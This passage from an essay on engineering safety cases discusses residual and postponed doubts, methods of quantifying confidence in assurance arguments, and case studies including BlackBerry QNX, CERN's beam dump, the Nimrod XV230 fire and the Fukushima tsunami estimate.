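Leaving addressed doubts off the record does little harm if every refutation was correct, but developers may have marked some as addressed without fully refuting them. Residual doubts must stay on record, so a developer who honestly accepts a doubt as residual has to show the evaluator more than one who calls it "addressed". This gives developers an incentive to call doubts addressed. Requiring them to hand over both kinds would fix this with little extra work.

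Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues (2011), in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, handle doubts in a *confidence argument*, separate from the safety argument that explains why the system is safe. The confidence argument documents how much confidence the safety argument's structure and basis deserve. Some researchers call these doubts *assurance deficits*, a term Graydon treats as another name for defeaters.

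In the confidence argument, the developers can argue that a remaining deficit is acceptable. For the third fault, they could claim that the sensor records come from similar weather and that the sensors fail independently, and support each claim with evidence. A reviewer could then challenge each claim separately. In Assurance 2.0, both claims could sit in one paragraph of justification, where a weak one is easier to miss. The drawback of a confidence argument is that developers have a second argument to write and reviewers have a second one to check, although Hawkins and colleagues say that separating the two helps keep superfluous material out. The extra work seems worthwhile for a doubt about a fault that could bring down an aircraft, but probably not for a warning about coding style.

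### Whether the numbers can be trusted

Most of the percentages in such calculations are someone's judgement, and the formulas that combine them can also mislead. In a NASA report, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) tested published methods by changing their inventors' examples. They found that the methods could give implausible results, and concluded that the methods need more validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system. They also knew of little evidence that any of the methods would be trustworthy when practitioners used them. The inventors had usually offered a single example with a plausible answer, and had not run controlled experiments or checked their methods against past systems.

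In one of the altered examples, a system is considered safe because its developers have eliminated every hazard on a list, which holds only if the list is complete. When Graydon and Holloway cut the confidence that the list was complete from 99.9 percent to 0.01 percent, the calculated confidence in safety fell only from about 90 percent to 86 percent. It should have fallen much further, because eliminating the two listed hazards is little evidence of safety if the list has almost certainly missed others.

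Bloomfield and Rushby's own early formulas had a different problem. One multiplied the confidence in the supporting claims, and the other added up the doubts about them. Suppose three claims have confidence of 90, 85 and 80 percent. Multiplying them gives 61.2 percent, but deleting the weakest claim and its evidence raises the result to 76.5 percent. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledged this in their 2024 paper, but replied that the remaining argument would no longer be deductive, so the developers would have to repair it and reconsider the numbers. In a note added in August 2025, they stopped recommending either formula for general use.

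In their replacement, published in December 2025 as *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby choose the formula according to how the supporting claims work together. If testing and static analysis independently support the same conclusion, the method multiplies the doubts, so doubts of 5 and 10 percent leave 0.5 percent. If the claims cover separate parts of a problem, such as different hazards, it takes a weighted average. If each step depends on the success of the one before, it multiplies the confidence in each step given the earlier ones.

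For the three claims at 90, 85 and 80 percent, adding up the doubts gives 55 percent confidence, while the formula for independent evidence gives 99.7 percent. An author who wrongly assumes that two tests are independent could therefore overstate the confidence by far more than any error in the original estimates would.

The twelve small doubts show the same problem. If an analyst treats them as doubts about twelve equally important parts of the system and averages them, the overall doubt is 0.5 percent instead of 6 percent. This is correct if each doubt is a 0.5 percent chance of a problem in one part that carries a twelfth of the total risk, but wrong if each doubt has a 0.5 percent chance of defeating the whole claim. An evaluator should check whether each percentage applies to one part or to the whole claim before accepting the total.

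The 2025 report keeps the four severity levels but renames residual doubts "residual concerns", because "doubt" now means one minus confidence. Its discussion of residual concerns does not repeat the 2022 bound. Developers may leave these concerns out of the confidence calculation, on the grounds that the severity levels have already shown them to be negligible, or they may estimate the chance that a concern will have no impact and include that estimate in the calculation. The first option makes the severity judgements crucial, because developers could report 99 percent confidence without counting any of the concerns they had accepted.

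Bloomfield and Rushby also respond to Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples with a new method that fixes the problem. It multiplies by the confidence in the hazard list, so the result falls from 89.9 percent to 0.009 percent when the list becomes almost worthless.

Another counterexample has twenty supporting claims, nineteen with 95 percent confidence and one with 5 percent. The average is still 90.5 percent. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that they calculate confidence only after people have judged every supporting claim to be true, and nobody would approve the weak one. That is reasonable for a claim at 5 percent, but it relies on the reviewers, not the formula, to catch weak claims. A tired reviewer might approve a claim at 60 percent, and the average would still be about 93 percent.

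Graydon and Holloway also showed that an author can change the result by splitting a claim. Two claims at 95 and 50 percent average 72.5 percent, but if the author divides the stronger one into ten claims at 95 percent each, the average rises to 90.9 percent. Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived, because smaller pieces of evidence would each deserve less confidence. Their weighted formula is a better answer, provided someone chooses the weights honestly. If the ten new claims share the weight of the original one, the result stays at 72.5 percent.

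These answers deal with particular counterexamples. Bloomfield and Rushby support the new method with derivations and worked examples, but they report no experiment or historical study of the kind Graydon and Holloway found missing. Bloomfield and Rushby say people should judge a case mainly by its logic and by how well it answers challenges, and use the percentages to compare arguments and find weak points. They recall that before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates although engineers had serious concerns about the O-ring seals in cold weather. Words can also mislead, as when officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion.

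A worked example in the 2025 report shows how even made-up numbers can be useful. Bloomfield and Rushby model a program that has to pass a set of tests, using probabilities they admit they "plucked from the air". In the model, a faulty program passes the tests 33 percent of the time. One reason is that the test oracle, which decides whether each test succeeded, is often wrong, though the original argument had assumed it was correct. Requiring a specification that is easy to test makes a correct oracle more likely and lowers the figure to 13 percent. Neither percentage is reliable enough to decide whether to release the program, but the comparison gives the developers a good reason to check the oracle before they accept any doubt about it as residual.

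## Doubts left open in air traffic control and operating system assurance

Sometimes developers can't yet refute a doubt but don't want to accept it as residual, because they expect evidence that will settle it. The test rig may not be finished, or the data may exist only once the system is running. Diemert and colleagues propose *incremental assurance* for this situation. The case contains the evidence available now and a plan for adding more, and it states how much confidence each addition would bring.

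### How confidence rises as evidence arrives

The author starts from one defeater and lists the evidence or claims that would answer it, including evidence that doesn't exist yet. The author then writes *inference rules*, each giving the level of confidence (unknown, low, moderate or high) that a particular combination of evidence would justify. Diemert and colleagues use words because these levels usually rest on engineering judgement, and they want the author to explain each level.

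Their smallest example is the doubt that a sorting routine contains a defect. The team has inspected the code and run unit tests, and accepts both results. It does not yet have a formal proof that the routine is correct, so the proof is marked "UNA", for unavailable, in the diagram. One rule gives moderate confidence for inspection and testing together, because neither can show that no defects remain. Another gives high confidence once the proof is added. The diagram therefore shows how far the team has got and what it still needs.

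New evidence can also lower confidence. If the software malfunctions in field trials, the author can add the trial reports under the defeater, with a rule for how much they weaken the answer to it.

The rules apply only when there is "sufficient confidence" in the evidence, which may have open doubts of its own. Diemert and colleagues consider it impractical to demand that no doubt remain, so they let the author decide how much is tolerable. They were still researching how to calculate that amount. Until there is a method, an author who wants to reach "moderate" can decide that a test report with two open doubts is good enough.

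### Two aircraft with the same code

The longer example, from air traffic control, draws on experience with a safety case that Raytheon Canada developed for a system delivered to Nav Canada, the country's air navigation provider. Controllers assign each aircraft a code, which the software uses to look up the aircraft's data. If two aircraft in the same airspace share a code, the screen could show one aircraft's altitude as the other's, and the two could come too close together. Duplicates are "not necessarily rare", but controllers and pilots normally resolve them before they become serious.

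The claim is that codes are unique over a tolerable interval of X seconds, though the example gives no value for X. One reason to doubt this is that an aircraft may arrive from another airspace with a code already in use. The proposed response is to detect the duplicate and resolve it in less than X seconds. Software tests, simulations and an analysis of historical field data provide the evidence for detection.

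The simulations may not have covered enough operating conditions, and their results alone don't resolve this doubt. Evidence that the scripts come from real operations gives low confidence at best, presumably because ordinary traffic contains few hazardous situations. An analysis showing that the scripts cover the identified hazardous scenarios would give high confidence, but it is unavailable.

Without better simulations, the team has too little confidence that the software detects duplicates in time, so it can't resolve the higher-level doubt about arriving aircraft with high confidence. Two other items in the same part of the argument are also open.

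| What is open | Mark | What would settle it | When it is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the simulations cover enough conditions | Unavailable (on the missing evidence) | An analysis of the hazardous scenarios covered | Not stated |
| Whether duplicates are resolved in time | Undeveloped | Not stated | Not stated |
| Whether the simulation models represent the real system | Residual | Not stated | Not stated |

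Diemert and colleagues also describe the doubt about the models as "left undeveloped". Unlike a residual doubt, an undeveloped one may simply not have been worked on yet. The doubt about the models also limits what the missing analysis can achieve, because if the models represent radar delays incorrectly, scripts for every hazardous scenario would still give misleading results.

The example is only an illustration. It does not report whether anyone supplied the analysis, or how the real system performed in service.

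### Postponing a doubt and dismissing it

To postpone a doubt, a team has to name the evidence that will settle it and say when that evidence is due, whereas dismissing a doubt means deciding that it needs no more work. The two can look the same in a safety case because both leave the doubt unanswered. If the evidence for a postponed doubt never arrives and nobody asks for it, the doubt can end up dismissed without anyone having judged it unimportant.

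The example doesn't fully postpone the doubt about the simulations, because it identifies the missing analysis but gives no date for it. The published pattern doesn't require a date or the name of whoever is responsible. An author could add both in one line, such as "simulation team, 30 June, before first operational use".

The evidence also has to be able to confirm the doubt. Here the missing item is worded as a finding that the scripts cover the hazardous scenarios, so the author has written down the result before anyone has done the analysis. Suppose the team has identified forty such scenarios and the analysis finds that the scripts cover thirty-one. The doubt was justified, but a reader who checks only whether the analysis has been delivered would raise the confidence from low to high. Stating in advance what result would count as a pass would be safer, because the team would then know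 that it had to write and run scripts for the other nine scenarios.

Starting the safety case early leaves more time to address doubts. In *Driving the Development Process from the Safety Case*, Hobbs, Joyce and Diemert (2024) recommend building it incrementally from early in development, and report seeing the benefits in industries including rail, aerospace and nuclear energy. If someone raises the doubt about the simulations while the team is planning them, the team can include the hazardous scenarios from the start, but a month before approval it will probably have to postpone dealing with it.

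### When approval comes before the evidence

If approval depends on the missing analysis, the team has a strong reason to finish it. Once the system is in service, the engineers may move to another project, and withdrawing software that controllers use every day would be expensive.

Approving the system first can still be reasonable. Some evidence comes only from operation, such as how often the software misses a real duplicate, and controllers and pilots may catch the ones it misses. But whoever approves the system accepts the risk for as long as the doubt stays open. If there are ten duplicates a month and the software misses one in a hundred, the expected number of misses is 0.6 over six months, but 3.6 if the analysis slips to three years. If there is no deadline, the regulator has in effect accepted the risk for the life of the system, and should require the same justification as for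 any other residual doubt.

A regulator that approves before the evidence arrives should therefore say what happens if that evidence is late or unfavourable. It could require controllers to check codes by hand whenever an aircraft enters the airspace, and lift that requirement only when a satisfactory analysis arrives. The team would still have a reason to finish the analysis.

In *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Diemert (2026) proposes a method with separate criteria for deploying a system and for continuing to operate it. Confidence in a claim can depend on whether a piece of evidence is available and on live measurements from the system, so it can fall after approval, and the method includes a step for deciding how to respond. Diemert tested the method with several analyses and a case study. He says little is known about whether practitioners have adopted existing methods of assessing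 confidence.

### What BlackBerry QNX did with the problems it found

*Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019) is BlackBerry QNX's account of using eliminative argumentation on its commercial operating system. The company reports that it prepared six assurance cases for the system between 2010 and 2016. Each contained two versions of the argument, a conventional diagram for the auditors and a probability model to convince the company's own safety engineers. All six satisfied the auditors. For the 2018 certification, QNX added eliminative argumentation to the diagram and found that it no longer needed the probability model. It also found more than twenty problems that the earlier cases had missed.

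Hobbs attributes much of this to a change in the question. QNX requires programmers to publish the results of static analysis when they submit code for review. In earlier years programmers said that they followed this rule, and an audit of randomly chosen reviews supported this. For the new case, they were asked whether they could think of any occasion when someone had not followed it. Some then said that code revised after a review did not always come with new results. This had worried them for some time, but they had set the doubt aside as not serious enough to report, so it had not reached anyone writing a safety case.

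QNX fixed the trivial problems immediately. Others needed process changes that would take time, so QNX made thirteen "Concession Requests" to the certification body, TÜV Rheinland. In each, the company identifies a paragraph of the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 that it does not fully meet, sets out a plan to fix the problem and promises regular updates. This is much closer to a genuine postponement than the air traffic control example, because someone outside the company has the plan and can ask about progress. But QNX already knew the problems were real, so it was postponing the repair rather than the investigation. Hobbs gives no deadlines and does not say whether QNX completed all thirteen plans.

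He describes two doubts that the team could not immediately eliminate, but does not say whether either led to a concession request. One was that QNX might not always send customers its periodic document about bugs that might affect safety on time. An investigation found that the document had sometimes gone out late. The company added a measure of timely delivery to its quarterly quality review, so managers can now check each quarter whether the problem has returned.

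The other doubt concerned fault injection testing, in which engineers introduce errors to see how the system responds. The team concluded that its tests were not truly representative of the random errors that occur in the field. Diemert and colleagues note that ISO 26262 highly recommends this testing for the most critical software, but a company could learn little from it if the errors are unrealistic. Hobbs says QNX has taken steps to make them more realistic, but he doesn't say how realistic they would have to be for QNX to consider the doubt settled.

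This is the company's own report, and it has no comparison group. The engineers had six earlier cases to learn from, and the new question might have worked just as well without the new method. Hobbs acknowledges that ordinary audits could have found the same problems. He doesn't say how many problems each earlier case uncovered, so it is hard to know whether twenty is unusual. It is still telling that changing the question exposed problems missed in six successful certifications. There is less evidence that the product became safer, because Hobbs reports no measurement of safety before and after.

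### How CERN's experts judged the doubts that outsiders set aside

In *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases* (2025), Viger, Joyce and colleagues studied the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, by diverting its beams into a graphite block before they can damage the machine. Four engineers spent about 92 working days writing an assurance case from public documents, and listed 105 defeaters. Three senior CERN experts then reviewed the case.

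The team had classified three of the doubts as "Not Relevant", which it defined as posing no significant risk. That definition is closer to the negligibility test than to the relevance test. The CERN experts agreed about only one of the three. The other two were relevant, but CERN already had measures against them, so misclassifying them did no harm. Three dismissals are far too few to estimate an error rate, and the team that made them were not CERN engineers. But the experts could correct the two errors only because the team had kept the dismissed doubts on its list.

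The team also left nine doubts as residual. *Assurance Case Arguments in the Large*, an earlier report on the same case by Millet, Diemert and colleagues, defines residual doubts as unresolved but acceptable. Viger and colleagues, however, explain that the team left some doubts residual because it could not find evidence in the public documents, rather than because it judged them acceptable. The CERN experts said that two of the nine were already mitigated. They confirmed the other seven, along with three doubts about scenarios that the documents had not explored. Millet and colleagues say that these ten doubts expose "unmitigated risks". Viger and colleagues say only that the public documents did not detail them, which is the safer conclusion because CERN may have dealt with some of them in internal documents.

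The collider was already operating, so CERN could monitor open doubts but could not settle them before approval. In *A discussion on the use of Eliminative Argumentation*, Rees, Casey and colleagues (2023) derived nineteen performance indicators from the case, mainly from its claims and its residual and undeveloped items. For example, the system should remove the beam during a brief gap between particles, and under one indicator at most one removal a year may miss that gap. Exceeding the limit would give engineers a definite reason to re-examine the argument. CERN's experts said their existing system for analysing failures already covered most of the indicators. After a failure, the collider can resume only when its backups are working again.

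*The Safety Case as a Process Driver* (Hobbs, 2024) reports that a Canadian flight school reopened doubts in a simpler way, by treating incident reports as defeaters of its safety case.

Diemert and Joyce published an earlier practitioner paper in 2020, covering four automotive systems, two rail systems and one industrial control system. According to Viger and colleagues, it reports that eliminative argumentation increased confidence and helped independent assessors. They add that it presents its lessons informally and that the full cases are not public. Their summary does not include the number of doubts the teams set aside. Hobbs does not give a number for QNX either, saying only that the engineers eliminated most of the possible problems they raised. Neither the QNX account nor the CERN studies report whether any of the doubts set aside went on to contribute to a failure. A company could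 find out by keeping a dated list of the doubts it sets aside and comparing it with its incident reports.

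## The Nimrod safety case and the fire risk judged improbable

One doubt that did contribute to a disaster concerned a hot-air duct on the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 was supporting coalition forces in southern Afghanistan. According to the Defence Secretary's statement in BATTLESPACE Updates' *Parliamentary Questions* (2007), the crew had signs of a fire in the bomb bay about 90 seconds after taking on 22,000 lb of fuel from a tanker aircraft. All fourteen people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), the barrister who reviewed the loss for the government, said in a speech that the crew could not have controlled the fire because it started low in the fuselage, where they could not reach it and no automatic system would put it out.

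In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave accepted an RAF Board of Inquiry's findings on the physical causes of the aircraft's loss and examined how its safety case had dealt with the danger. In the executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It had cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. He concluded that people working with proper skill and care would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss.

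### Fuel and hot air in the same compartment

The Nimrod had a *cross-feed duct*, a pipe that carried hot air between engines so that the crew could shut them down and restart them in flight. Haddon-Cave said in his speech that these pipes were at 400 degrees. The Society of Petroleum Engineers explains that the duct ran close to fuel pipes and through the bottom of a compartment beside the No. 7 fuel tank, where leaked fuel could collect.

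The danger built up over twenty years. Hawker Siddeley fitted the duct in about 1969. British Aerospace added a cooling pack with its own hot duct in about 1979, and a permanent air-to-air refuelling system in about 1989. Haddon-Cave found design flaws at all three stages.

Enemy forces cut short the work at the crash site and most of the wreckage later disappeared, so the Board relied on photographs and recovered recording equipment. Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the hot duct ignited the fuel, but was less certain where the fuel came from. He thought the most likely source was an overflow during refuelling, and the second most likely was a leak from a fuel coupling. He thought it much less likely that hot air from a failed duct had damaged a coupling.

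The Nimrod already had a history of fuel leaks. According to FlightGlobal, the Board found that the Ministry of Defence had failed for around two decades to fully recognise the risk from them. Haddon-Cave called this history a case of *normalised deviance*, in which people get used to a fault because it has not yet hurt anyone. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* adds that people treated the incidents as one-offs. A single leak that causes no fire is easy to repair and forget, so only someone who counts the leaks will notice that they keep happening.

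### A warning dismissed as crew-room talk

In 1998, after reviewing the Nimrod fleet, a team from the RAF's Inspectorate of Flight Safety gave the ministry a broader warning. It had found too few people, declining experience and falling morale. It reported that the force was endangering safety by trying to keep up its old level of activity with fewer staff and fewer serviceable aircraft.

A chapter of the review, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, describes how those who met to discuss the report that September dismissed its concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment lacking substantive evidence and focus". They seem to have judged the credibility of the people who raised the concerns as well as that of the concerns themselves. Haddon-Cave heard many of the same concerns when he visited the Nimrod's base ten years later.

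The complaint about evidence had some merit. The team was mainly concerned about the strain on the fleet, and reading about morale could not have led anyone to a badly placed duct. But Bloomfield and colleagues' rule would have helped, because it requires someone either to sharpen a vague doubt or to show that it is unwarranted. A manager could have asked which faults were becoming more common on the ageing aircraft, and maintenance records might have held the answer. Instead, the ministry wanted substantive evidence from the people who were worried. Six years later, its project team judged a catastrophic fire risk tolerable on very little evidence.

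### How Hazard H73 became "tolerable"

Regulations introduced in September 2002 required a safety case for military aircraft. BAE Systems, the successor to British Aerospace, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod safety case, which included identifying and assessing the hazards. The ministry's Nimrod Integrated Project Team, which managed the aircraft and was BAE's customer, carried out the third phase. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

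BAE identified the fire hazard from the duct and listed it as Hazard H73. The table shows how the hazard moved through the process, as Haddon-Cave reconstructed it.

| Stage | Who acted | What happened | Test applied to H73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | BAE Systems | H73 stayed "Open" and "Unclassified" | None |
| Handover meetings, 2004 | BAE Systems | BAE gave the impression that the work was complete | None |
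| Sign-off | Project team and QinetiQ | Both approved BAE's work | None |
| Sentencing of outstanding risks | Project team | H73 became "Tolerable" | Negligibility, on an inadequate basis |

H73 was one of many unfinished entries. BAE had left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified". Because H73 was in both groups, and other hazards may have been too, the unfinished share was at least 40 percent but somewhat below 70. For many of these hazards, BAE recommended only "further work". This recommendation resembles a postponement, but it doesn't name the evidence that would settle the doubt.

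Haddon-Cave found that BAE deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left in this state. The project team and QinetiQ came away from the handover meetings with a false sense of security. Afterwards the project team had to *sentence* the outstanding risks (decide how serious each one was), and it put H73 in the "Tolerable" category.

At the inquest into the deaths, Air Commodore George Baber, who had led the project team, said that the possibility of an explosion had been graded "improbable" and should have been graded higher, Army Technology reported. He also said that having fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot-air pipe was a "fundamental design flaw". A BBC report copied into the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)* dates the grading to a meeting in August 2004.

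This is hard to reconcile fully with Haddon-Cave's account, in which H73 was unclassified when BAE handed over its work. Perhaps someone had entered a provisional likelihood before the assessment was finished. "Improbable" describes only how likely an event is, while "tolerable" is a judgement about the whole risk, including the harm. A fire that nobody can reach or put out is about as harmful as a fault on an aircraft can be, so rating H73 as tolerable depended almost entirely on the estimate that the fire was extremely unlikely.

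### What a supported probability would have looked like

The assessors could have supported a low probability by dividing the event into parts and looking for data on each. Suppose, with invented figures, that maintenance records showed one fuel leak in the compartment for every 2,000 flying hours, and tests showed that one leak in 50 would reach exposed hot metal and catch fire. That would mean an average of one such fire every 100,000 hours, or one every ten years if the fleet flew 10,000 hours a year. If someone objected that the true proportion was one leak in 500, further tests could settle the disagreement.

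The ministry was poorly equipped to make such a calculation for the real aircraft. Haddon-Cave criticised it for not monitoring trends in leaks or analysing past duct failures, and an assessor would have wanted those records first. The Board also considered the way hazards in this compartment were categorised "overly optimistic", according to FlightGlobal.

Even with an accurate leak rate for the couplings, the assessors might have misjudged the fire risk. Haddon-Cave thought the fuel that destroyed XV230 had most likely overflowed during refuelling, and a calculation based only on leaking couplings would have omitted that source. The assessors would also have had to consider how else fuel could get into the compartment, and the refuelling system was an obvious place to look.

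A reviewer can often tell a supported probability from a bare label by asking what new fact would change it. In the invented calculation, twice as many leaks would mean twice as many expected fires. If the rating is only the word "improbable", it is unclear which events, if any, should change it. In November 2004 a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". Work on the safety case continued into 2005, but the project team still treated H73 as tolerable.

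ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, warns its inspectors about similar mistakes in nuclear safety cases. Some cases give unrealistically low frequencies for unlikely events. In some, an unsupported assumption made early on is treated as fact in later sections. A probability label makes the second mistake easy, because the next person sees a completed table entry and has little reason to ask who chose the label.

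### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave thought a general malaise had undermined the whole process. Those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the safety case became a paperwork exercise. Human Factors 101 similarly argues that the assumption led people to document rather than analyse. An engineer who expects to find an aircraft safe can reasonably see an open hazard as unfinished paperwork.

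Thirty years of flying is real evidence, which a newly designed aircraft lacks. If these fires happened on average once every ten years, as in the invented example, a fleet would have only about a 5 percent chance of flying for 30 years without one. An engineer who knew only that a fleet had flown that long without such a fire could fairly conclude that the rate was probably lower.

However, the aircraft had changed since 1974, and in 2004 its permanent refuelling system was only about 15 years old. Even if a flaw in that system caused an average of one fire every ten years, a fleet would have a 22 percent chance of getting through 15 years without one. The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq had also greatly increased the demands on the Nimrod. If crews were refuelling in the air more often, the record of those 15 years would have understated the risk in 2004.

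Ageing weakens the argument further. A long record shows that the seals and ducts worked when they were newer, but they wear out with use. The ministry had planned to retire this version of the Nimrod in 2006, but delays to its replacement meant it would have to fly longer. The people who relied on the aircraft's age as evidence of safety should also have treated it as a reason to inspect the aircraft more closely.

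*DesCert* (2022), a research report on designing systems for certification, explains the missed hazard differently. It argues that the safety case drew attention away from the simple requirement that fuel and a source of ignition should not meet outside the combustion chamber. Anyone could have checked the Nimrod against this requirement by looking at a drawing of the compartment. Someone would then have had to justify or fix the duct's position as a violation, and the assessors would not have started by asking how improbable a fire was. Such a rule is quick to apply and needs no leak data, but it works only where the danger can be stated that simply, which excludes something like a third sensor failure in a flight control system.

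### Why independent review did not correct it

QinetiQ was supposed to catch this kind of mistake. According to Haddon-Cave, the company never clarified what its role involved, sent a poorly briefed person to the critical handover meeting and asked no intelligent questions there. It then signed off BAE's work without reading any of BAE's reports. The project team did not read the reports carefully. It also failed to properly appoint an Independent Safety Advisor to audit the case and did not follow its own Safety Management Plan.

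A second reviewer helps only if they examine the evidence independently. Suppose two reviewers each have an 80 percent chance of noticing that a catastrophic hazard has no classification. If they read the reports independently, both will miss it only one time in 25. If both rely on what the developer tells them at a meeting, the second reviewer adds almost nothing. Two organisations approved the Nimrod safety case, but neither had properly checked the work.

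The missed hazard, H73, also differs from the doubts that an assessor could delete from the keypad map, because it had a number and a status, and a careful reader of BAE's reports could apparently have found it. Recording a doubt lets a later reviewer question it, but only if they read the record. The Assurance 2.0 software would have kept the case open until someone dealt with H73, but the project team could have done that with the single word "tolerable".

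The project team worked under heavy pressure. The ministry's logistics organisation was trying to cut its output costs by 20 percent over five years while supporting two wars. People described the team leader's job as "awesome", and Baber told the review that he felt "abandoned" when the ministry removed a level of supervision above him. The ministry had also abolished the post of Chief Engineer RAF, and full airworthiness audits had ceased. Haddon-Cave says these changes partly explain the failures of the team's leaders but do not excuse them. The changes also left fewer people who might have asked why H73 was tolerable.

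Some critics think Haddon-Cave blamed the wrong people. The website *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings* argues that the systemic failures dated back to the mid-1980s, and that he disregarded evidence of this by starting his account in 1998. It also objects that the officers he named had no right of reply. If the earlier date is right, the presumption of safety was older and more widespread than the review suggests. Either way, there was little evidence for the rating of H73.

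### One bad rating among many

H73 shows that people can record a risk as negligible without estimating it, but it cannot show how often such judgements are wrong. The review concentrated on this hazard because an aircraft had burned. *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) calls the loss "an accident waiting to happen", a description that relies partly on hindsight.

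The percentages of open and unclassified hazards measure how much work BAE left unfinished, so they don't supply an error rate either. Some of the unfinished hazards may have been negligible, since a label chosen without analysis can be correct by luck. To find out how often these ratings are wrong, engineers would have to reassess every hazard that the project team called tolerable, using leak records, tests and drawings but without seeing the original rating, and then compare the results. They would also have to do this for fleets that never had an accident, since a fleet chosen because of a crash is likely to have worse ratings than most.

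### Apologies and "Risk Cases"

The Defence Secretary, Bob Ainsworth, apologised again for the mistakes when he presented the review to Parliament (*MOD responds to publication of Nimrod review*, 2009). The next day, BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its internal procedures, and apologised for them "unreservedly" (*Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, 2009). This admission was narrower than Haddon-Cave's finding that BAE deliberately withheld the number of unfinished hazards from its customer.

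In December, Ainsworth told Parliament how the government was implementing the recommendations. The measures included a new military aviation authority and changes to the ministry's relationship with industry (UK Parliament, *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement*, 2009). Haddon-Cave had asked for a truly independent airworthiness authority and a culture in which people ask questions.

He also wanted to rename safety cases "Risk Cases", so that the people writing them would stop assuming safety and focus on managing risk. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* lists six qualities he wanted them to have: succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite. He had found that safety cases were often too long and obscure, and that some of the bulk was there to justify an invoice or add what he called a "thud factor". A shorter case would make it harder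 for a project team to overlook that work on at least 40 percent of its hazards was unfinished.

"Home-grown" means that the organisation operating the aircraft writes its own safety case. The operator's mechanics know which couplings leak, and an outside contractor may never ask them. But the operator is also the most likely to believe its aircraft is safe, so an outsider still needs to read the case.

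The new name did not last in the military rules. *RA1205 Issue 8*, a later regulation, still requires an "Air System Safety Case". The change of attitude matters more than the name, and ONR expresses it in its advice to "assume it's unsafe until proven safe". Under that rule, an unclassified fire hazard counts against the aircraft until someone produces evidence of safety, and 30 years of flying would be only part of that evidence.

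A later military manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, calls for independent assurance by people free from undue commercial, peer or rank pressure, but leaves open how to arrange it. Such independence alone would not have made QinetiQ read the reports. The manual's questions for reviewers may do more to ensure that reports are read. One asks for an overview of the hazard controls that are likely to be weak and how critical each one is, which a reviewer who has only attended a handover meeting would struggle to give. The manual also lists air-to-air refuelling among the higher-risk activities that every safety case must address explicitly.

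## The tsunami estimate set aside at Fukushima Daiichi

The Nimrod team rated a fire "improbable" without calculating how likely it was, whereas engineers at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had a calculation showing that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the plant. They reported it to a senior manager of the operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), in June 2008. The main buildings of reactors 1 to 4 stood on ground 10 metres high. The manager asked for further study. On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami across the site, and three reactors melted down.

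Much of the detail comes from a June 2025 judgment of the Tokyo High Court, which cleared TEPCO's former directors of liability to the company. The judges did not accept all of the directors' version of events. For example, they rejected the manager's testimony that the June meeting never reached the subject of protective works.

### The 2002 assessment and the plant's design

In July 2002 the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, a government body, published an assessment of the Japan Trench, where one tectonic plate slides under another off the north-east coast. It covered *tsunami earthquakes*, which produce a much larger tsunami than their shaking would suggest. The headquarters' seismologists counted three in 400 years: two off Sanriku, north of Fukushima, in 1611 and 1896, and one off Boso, to the south, in 1677. They had no record of one off Fukushima, but because the plates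 meet in much the same way along the whole trench, they concluded that one of about magnitude 8 could happen anywhere along it.

Three such earthquakes in 400 years is an average of 0.225 every 30 years. If they happen at random and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in 30 years is 1 − e^(−0.225), or about 20 percent. The seismologists estimated the chance at about 6 percent for a single 200-kilometre stretch, such as the one off Fukushima.

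TEPCO had assumed a much smaller tsunami than this implied. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the company planned in 1966 for a water level of 3.122 metres, based on the 1960 Chilean earthquake. In February 2002, five months before the assessment, the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a method for estimating tsunamis at nuclear plants. Using this method, which placed no tsunami source in the trench off Fukushima, TEPCO raised the figure to between 5.4 and 5.7 metres.

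In August 2002, soon after the new assessment came out, the regulator asked TEPCO to calculate the tsunami it implied. A TEPCO engineer resisted for about 40 minutes, and they agreed that he would first ask one of the seismologists how the headquarters had reached its view. The seismologist told him that some members, himself included, had objected to counting three tsunami earthquakes. TEPCO then proposed to treat the assessment as one possibility in a research project on tsunami probabilities, and the regulator did not object. Nobody calculated the tsunami for another five and a half years.

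### The 15.7-metre calculation and the referral

In 2006 the regulator told utilities to recheck their plants against new earthquake guidelines. TEPCO's civil engineers decided they had to include the assessment, because a seismologist who strongly supported it would review the results. In January 2008 they asked a subsidiary to work out what an earthquake like the one in 1896 would do if it happened off Fukushima, under the worst conditions for the plant.

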